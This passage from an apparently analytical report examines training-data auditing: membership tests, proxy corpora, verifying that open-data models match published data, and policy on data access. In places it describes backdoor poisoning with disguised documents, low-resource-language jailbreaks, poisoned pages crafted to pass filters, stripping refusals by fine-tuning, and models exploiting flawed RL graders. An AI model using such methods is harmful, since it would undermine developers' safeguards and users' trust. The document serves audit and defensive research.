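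n ≈ (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

which rounds up to 13 pairs. When the team repeatedly drew 13 pairs from its results, the test succeeded in 81 percent of draws.

A publisher might be able to show that a model trained on its archive even if it can't show that any particular article was used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate tasks and adds a third, finding the suspicious parts of a collection.

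But 13 documents are enough only if the publisher also has a very good reference model and 13 comparable documents that it knows the developer didn't use. If the two sets aren't comparable, adding more documents doesn't fix the test. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, and the model had trained on neither, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

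Most people use models that have been through post-training. The team put the new model and the twin through Ai2's official post-training, and 89 percent of the average effect survived. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because scores became more variable. By the same calculation as before, a collection would then need about 21 pairs. The set of documents with the strongest signal also changed considerably, so post-training hurts tests of single documents more than the 89 percent figure suggests.

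### Repeated papers and repeated sentences

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some papers into the training data more than once. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the test with the twin caught 6 percent of papers after one exposure, 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. The rates at the higher counts are imprecise because each is based on only about 100 pairs. In Nik Khah's study, sentences with hundreds of copies were still hard to detect.

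Differences in text length, reference model and timing could explain why. This is an interpretation, because neither study varied all three while keeping everything else the same.

The sentences had 10 to 16 words, while the papers averaged nearly 9,000 tokens. A longer text gives the test more tokens to average over. With only the first 16 tokens of each paper, the AUC in the coin-flip study was 0.587 after one exposure, close to the loss test's AUC on sentences with hundreds of copies. With 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.726, and including the rest of the paper barely increased it.

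Using the twin as a reference model removes nearly all the variation in loss that comes from some texts being easier to predict than others. On the same documents, the loss test without a reference did barely better than guessing. The sentence study's main test had no reference either. The study also used Pythia for comparison, but Pythia had a different tokenizer and different training data, and had usually trained on the same sentence too.

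A paper repeated eight times in 50 billion tokens appears about once every 6 billion tokens. A sentence that occurs 100 times in 4 trillion tokens appears about once every 40 billion, so the model has more time to forget it between repeats. Hubble likewise showed that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. The repeated papers were also added during the last stage of training, while the sentence counts cover only the pretraining data.

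Forgetting was substantial even within mid-training. For documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage, at most 21 percent of the initial effect remained at the end, compared with 82 percent for those inserted in the last sixth. Early and late documents were still about equally detectable in the finished model. The learning rate falls during mid-training, so early documents had a much larger initial effect, which offset their greater loss.

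Text length and the reference model probably matter most of the three, since both made a large difference after a single exposure. Inserting sentences and whole papers into the same training run, with the same number of copies of each, would test this directly.

### Near-copies of a document

Even a strong signal may come from a different version of the text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on news articles, which often appear on several sites with small changes. They set the test's threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of articles when the model had trained on neither the article nor any near-copy. When the model had trained on near-copies but not the article itself, the test flagged the article 99.7 percent of the time.

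Removing articles that were at least 80 percent similar and retraining didn't eliminate false accusations, because the less similar versions that remained still caused them. Paraphrases caused far fewer. Fine-tuning usually leaves a stronger trace than pretraining, so the error rate may be lower for pretraining data.

How much near-copies matter depends on the claim. If a newspaper wants to show that a developer copied an agency story from its website, a positive result is poor evidence, because the model may have trained on another paper's version. Near-copies are much less of a problem if the agency that wrote the story only wants to know whether the model trained on some version of it.

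## What open-data models can and cannot show about other models

Membership tests reveal little about a closed-data model's training text, so most of what outsiders know about how training text shapes a model comes from open-data models. A study of Olmo 3 might find that repetition makes the model more likely to recite a passage, that ten copies are usually enough, or that the passage came from a particular website. The effect of repetition probably holds for Claude too, but the number of copies needed may be very different, and the website may not be in Claude's training data at all.

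### Evidence that findings carry over

As far as outsiders can tell, developers build closed-data models much as Ai2 builds Olmo. They train a transformer or a similar network to predict the next token, and take much of the training text from the public web. Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of five corpora suggests that facts common in Dolma are also common in secret corpora that draw on the web.

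Several trends also hold over a wide range of model sizes. Verbatim recall rose steadily with model size in Carlini and colleagues' tests, and the same number of poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. Such trends are unlikely to stop just above the largest model a university can afford to train.

Researchers have also found some of the same effects in closed-data models, which is better evidence. Of the 38 models that Smith and colleagues tested, 37 gave better references for topics with more published works. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, and training on reworded test questions raised the scores of two Qwen models. Zingg and colleagues add that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models comes from work on open-weight models that was later applied to closed ones. Attack prompts developed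 on one model sometimes work on an unrelated one, which suggests that separately trained models have a lot in common.

These results cover recall, copying and test scores. They don't cover the experiments that removed hazardous text or changed the text about AI. Those experiments require training from scratch on altered data, which outsiders can't do with a model whose data is secret. Only the developer of a frontier model can test whether filtering would keep that model from learning dangerous biology.

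### Differences in capability, data and training

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably the strongest open-data model, if a corpus with some parts missing counts as open. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it 47.7 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* put the strongest closed model of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, at 61.

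| Model | Weights | Training data | Score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | closed | 61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | closed | 53.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | mostly public | 47.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | closed | 39.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | open | mostly public | 36.0 |

Developers of closed-data models have released stronger ones since June, so the gap of about 13 points has probably grown.

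Most corpus studies use models much weaker than Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. But the Olmo releases are more complete than Nemotron 3 Ultra's. On Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, two Olmo 3 models and Apertus 70B share the top score of 89 out of 100. Researchers therefore have to choose between the more capable model and the one with fewer gaps in its data.

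The training text also differs. Closed-data developers can train on licensed books, paywalled journals or private code that the owners would not let them publish, and Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which such data improved models. Open-data developers leave some material out for legal reasons. Dolma excludes Books3, for example, so a study of OLMo would probably underestimate how much of a popular novel a commercial model can recite.

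Synthetic text is a less obvious problem, because the model that wrote it may have been trained on secret data. NVIDIA's post-training data for mathematics and code consists largely of answers written by other language models. Apertus's developers also trained it on model-written answers, some of which another model had scored against a Swiss charter of values. Zingg and colleagues point to evidence that a model trained on another's output can inherit its traits through signals a reader wouldn't notice. A researcher could find the synthetic example that taught Apertus a habit and still not know where the habit began.

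Findings from open-data models are least likely to carry over to behaviour that arises in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. If the grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it even if no document describes how. The published data would include the training problems, and perhaps the grader's code, but the model learned the exploit from answers it wrote during training. Recovering those answers requires complete logs or repeating the training.

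Other researchers could in principle repeat Nemotron 3 Ultra's reinforcement learning. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, NVIDIA published the model's training environments, meaning the tasks and the software that runs them. Most groups couldn't afford to use them at the original scale. Lambert thinks fully open recipes for post-training "are about as far behind as they ever have been" and are falling further behind. A habit that shows up in Olmo 3 after nine days of post-training may be a poor guide to what a commercial model learns from a much longer run.

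### Searching a public corpus in place of a secret one

When a developer keeps its corpus secret, researchers sometimes search a public one as a proxy and treat the result as an estimate.

In their experiment on false capitals, Yu and colleagues counted the names of countries and cities in the Pile and used the counts for both Pythia and GPT-2, although OpenAI never published GPT-2's training text. Frequency had the same effect in GPT-2 as in Pythia, especially in the larger models. Models in both families were also less likely to replace the true capital with a commonly named false one, such as Beijing, than with an obscure one, such as Palikir.

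The Pile worked well here because the team only sorted the names into ten groups from rarest to most common, so only their order mattered. China is more common than Guinea-Bissau in any large English corpus. For less famous text, the order can change completely from one corpus to another. For Nik Khah's sentences from novels, using the Pile as a proxy for OLMo 2's data would have been little better than guessing.

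Errors in proxy counts usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, so finding a correlation with a proxy is informative, though it may still come from fame instead of repetition. A missing correlation may only mean that the proxy was poor. That may explain why the false-capital test on Qwen3-32B, which used a general word list, found no effect of frequency.

A proxy corpus can show that a model reproduces a public text verbatim. Hakimi and colleagues were testing a method for suppressing passages that Llama 2 had memorized. Meta hasn't released Llama 2's corpus, so they searched SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, and found 300 passages that Llama 2 could continue almost exactly for 20 tokens. They write that these examples "establish reproduction but not training-set membership". The model could have trained on another copy of the passage, or the passage could be predictable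 enough to continue without having seen it. Predictability would be hard to believe as an explanation for a match of several hundred tokens, but it is plausible for a near-match of 20.

A proxy can't show that a text was absent. If a novel isn't in SlimPajama, Meta may still have had it.

Searching a proxy corpus for hazardous text or test questions shows what a developer could have collected. If a dangerous protocol is in Common Crawl, anyone can read it on the web, which may be all a policymaker needs to know. The search can't show whether Anthropic's filter removed it. Similarly, a developer who used the May 2025 crawl without cleaning it would have trained on most of GSM8K's questions, but outsiders don't know which developers did.

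Researchers could measure how much accuracy they lose by using a proxy corpus. They could use counts from Dolma 3, the corpus Olmo 3 was trained on, to predict which facts the model recalls, then repeat the prediction with counts from the Pile. The drop in accuracy would indicate how far to trust the Pile as a proxy for a model whose corpus is secret. It would understate the loss if the secret corpus contained a lot of licensed text, which neither public corpus has.

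### Tying published weights to published data

All of this assumes that an open-data model came from its published corpus. Outsiders can't confirm that by retraining the model. Zingg and colleagues contrast this with open-source software, where anyone can rebuild a program from its code and check that the result matches the published program bit for bit.

They discuss several technical remedies:

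- **Proof of learning.** The developer keeps a record of training that others can check. Researchers have found ways to break it.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** The developer proves mathematically that it followed the stated procedure. This costs the developer too much to be practical.
- **Verifiable training.** An outsider repeats the training under controlled conditions. It has worked for a model with 1 billion parameters, but requires a lot of computing from whoever does the checking.
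- **Attested training.** The developer trains the model inside a sealed part of the processor, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights.

Attested training is the most promising of these for large models, because some NVIDIA processors already have the sealed environments it needs. So far it has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, and it replaces trust in the developer with trust in the company that makes the processor. Anyone could compare the signed record with an open-data model's published files, but users of a closed model would have no files to compare it with.

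How much this gap matters depends on what the developer might have done. Olmo 3 and Comma reproduce long passages from their published corpora, which is good evidence that they were trained on those documents. Some of the passages Comma reproduces begin with 50 tokens that occur only once in its corpus. In October 2026, Ai2 reported that Google had recreated the training run of Olmo 3 7B using Google's own software and processors. If a recreated model behaves like the original, the published data and recipe are probably close to those used to train the original.

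Neither kind of evidence rules out a small secret addition to the training data. If someone at Ai2 had added 250 poisoned documents to the real training run and left them out of the published files, Google's model and the original would differ only when somebody typed the trigger. A dishonest developer might also be able to publish the poisoned documents safely. Zingg and colleagues note that an attacker can disguise them so that no search would find them, and that a developer who was caught could blame whoever wrote the web pages.

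They also propose a way to limit a dishonest developer's control over the training data. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a large pool of text, and a public source of random numbers would then decide which documents go into training and in what order. Anyone planting poisoned documents would have to put more of them in the pool to be sure that enough were chosen, which would make them easier to find. But users still couldn't confirm that the developer had trained on the chosen documents.

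A developer has little reason to fake how often its corpus mentions Dante, but it could raise its benchmark scores by training on the test questions and removing them from the published files. A search that finds no test questions in a public corpus is therefore good evidence against accidental contamination, but weaker evidence against deliberate cheating.

### What attackers and auditors gain

Zingg and colleagues also ask whether openness makes a model easier to attack, even if its developer is honest. Harmful requests succeed more often in languages where a model is only moderately proficient, probably because it is proficient enough to answer the request but not to detect that it is harmful. An attacker with the training data can measure the amount of text in each language, look for languages missing from the safety training, and try those first.

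The advantage to an attacker seems small, since an attacker with the weights can try fifty languages and see which work. A developer can also run the same count and add safety training where there is little of it. Studies cited by Zingg and colleagues found that adding this training helps.

Publishing the filter is a bigger concern, because someone who knows how a developer selects web pages can write poisoned pages that pass. Zingg and colleagues cite several attacks of this kind. They worry about this partly because filtering is one of the few safeguards that keep working after the weights are public. Someone who wants hazardous text to stay in the corpus could use the same knowledge, but the developer would also have to collect that text.

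When a corpus is published as a list of web addresses, whoever controls an address can change the page behind it, so the next team to download the corpus may get different or maliciously altered text. If the list included a hash of each document, the team could detect the change.

Most of the added risk comes from open weights rather than open data. Anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals out of a model, and the developer can't recall the weights. Software companies can patch a flaw, but fine-tuning and unlearning often fail to remove one from a language model, and an attacker would keep the old version anyway. The same is true of Kimi K2.6 and other models with open weights and secret data. Zingg and colleagues call for research that measures the risk from weights, data and pipeline separately. Until then, the claim that publishing data makes an open-weight model noticeably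 more dangerous rests on plausible arguments and a few demonstrations.

Auditors gain more from the data than attackers do, at least for the questions that researchers study with corpora. Auditors can search the data for test questions, check whether a filter removed the hazardous text it targeted, and inspect the code that sets the order of the training data, which an insider could manipulate. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside projects that depended on the Olmo releases. One compared a model's stated knowledge cutoff with the cutoff its training data supports. Another used infini-gram to study how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names.

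Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights don't meaningfully help detect poisoned models. They also reject the idea that openness is safer in general. They suggest that publishing only the weights may be best for users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, since the data would be of limited use to those users and could attract lawsuits.

That advice makes sense for the users they describe, but it leaves out everybody else. Researchers learn the most from an open corpus, though they may never use the model for anything practical. Their findings help people who use other companies' models, so a developer that considers only its own customers has little reason to publish its corpus.

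### Legal claims and disappearing data

A developer also has a good reason not to publish its training data. A newspaper that suspects a closed-data developer of using its archive has to rely on membership tests, but it can search an open corpus for its articles in seconds. Zingg and colleagues write that open data gives copyright holders and people whose personal details appear in it "indisputable proof" of its use. The law is unsettled, and they say this has already reduced the number of developers who publish training data. A lawsuit could also affect users if it forced the developer to withdraw the model.

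Keeping training data secret is an imperfect defence, because researchers have extracted some of it from closed models by querying them. Removing personal details, deduplicating the corpus and training with the Goldfish objective all reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Nobody knows whether a court would consider these measures enough.

Some developers now publish most of their training data but hold back the rest, and others have stopped training from scratch. The first version of SEA-LION, a model from Singapore, had open training data, but the team built the third version on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, whose data is secret. The developer of the British model Jupiter-N released all of its own post-training data but started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose data is only partly public. Building on someone else's model saves a great deal of money, but outsiders can no longer trace the resulting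 model's knowledge to its source.

Existing corpora also shrink. The Finnish model Poro 34B counts as fully transparent in Zingg and colleagues' survey, yet some of its training datasets are no longer accessible or have lost their licences. Studies that used a withdrawn dataset cannot be repeated unless somebody kept a copy, and sharing that copy may be illegal.

### Who will train the next open-data model

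Much of the research on open corpora depends on Ai2, whose chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. The chair of its board, Bill Hilf, told the technology news site GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that such work is hard to do inside a nonprofit. He also said that Ai2 would continue to work on Olmo and that its programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

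By May, at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team, according to GeekWire. Luca Soldaini, the Dolma paper's first author, was among them. Lambert left separately. Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures" and said its mission was unchanged. GeekWire's sources also said that Ai2's main funder had stopped providing an annual budget and started funding individual proposals, which may make long, expensive training runs harder to plan.

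Ai2's later statements are more encouraging. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA. In that announcement, Iz Beltagy, who was on the original Olmo team and had returned to lead its research, named "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans. In October, Ai2 wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training" and that its design combines recurrent layers with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model.

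As of October 2026, Ai2 had not given up training Olmo from scratch. Its October announcement doesn't give the new model's size or release date, and a project can lose its funding or staff halfway. Ai2 has estimated that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort, in which case the whole project costs more than five times as much as the final run.

The supply of open-data models also depends heavily on NVIDIA. It is contributing $77 million of the $152 million behind the most complete ones, and it makes the most capable open-data model itself. NVIDIA sells processors for training models, so it benefits when more organizations can train them. If its interests changed, researchers could lose both that model and much of that funding. Apertus, which had a new version released in 2026, is a useful second source.

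### Public summaries and controlled searches

Governments could require developers who don't publish their data to reveal something about it. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and the models that generated any synthetic data. It asks for the amount of data only in broad ranges and doesn't require a list of individual works.

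Researchers can't use a summary like this to answer any of the four questions that draw them to open corpora for safety work, because each requires looking at the text. The summary would mainly help them choose better proxies. If a developer names Common Crawl and a certain archive of scientific papers, researchers know which public collections to search. A publisher that finds its domain on the list has evidence that the developer crawled its site, although a domain missing from the list may still have supplied text.

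The alternative is to keep the corpus private and let approved researchers search it. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent, since it gives vetted researchers access to some data from very large online platforms. Zingg and colleagues similarly suggest audits in which a government or an outside auditor could inspect a closed model's data under a confidentiality agreement.

| Question | EU public summary | Search access for vetted researchers |
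|---|---|---|
| Does frequency explain recall? | no, but it helps in choosing a proxy | yes, as a correlation |
| How much training text does the model reproduce? | no | yes, for verbatim copying |
| Where does hazardous knowledge come from? | only broad types of source | shows which texts were there, not which ones mattered |
| Are test scores inflated? | no | finds copied questions, not their effect on the score |

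Answering the third and fourth questions would require the developer's help even with a perfect search tool. To find out whether a model learned dangerous biology from certain papers, someone has to train a model without those papers. A developer could do this on a small scale and let outsiders choose what to remove.

A search tool can also leak the corpus, even if it reports only how often a string occurs. A user who knows the first line of a document can try each possible next word, keep the one that still has a match, and repeat until they have copied the whole document. The developer could prevent this by limiting queries, but a study of recall may need thousands. To check for contamination more safely, researchers could submit a whole test and receive only the share of questions that match. Developers would also see what users were searching for, which could discourage a publisher preparing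 a lawsuit from using the tool.

Auditors who can search a corpus still can't be sure that the model trained on it. Zingg and colleagues warn that an audit may partly cover data the developer never used, and that official approval could then create unearned trust. Researchers could partially check this by prompting the model for long passages it has memorized and searching the corpus for each one. A few missing passages wouldn't prove anything, because Bordt and Pawelczyk's model could complete passages that never appeared word for word in its training data. If dozens of long passages from different books were missing, the corpus index would most likely be incomplete.
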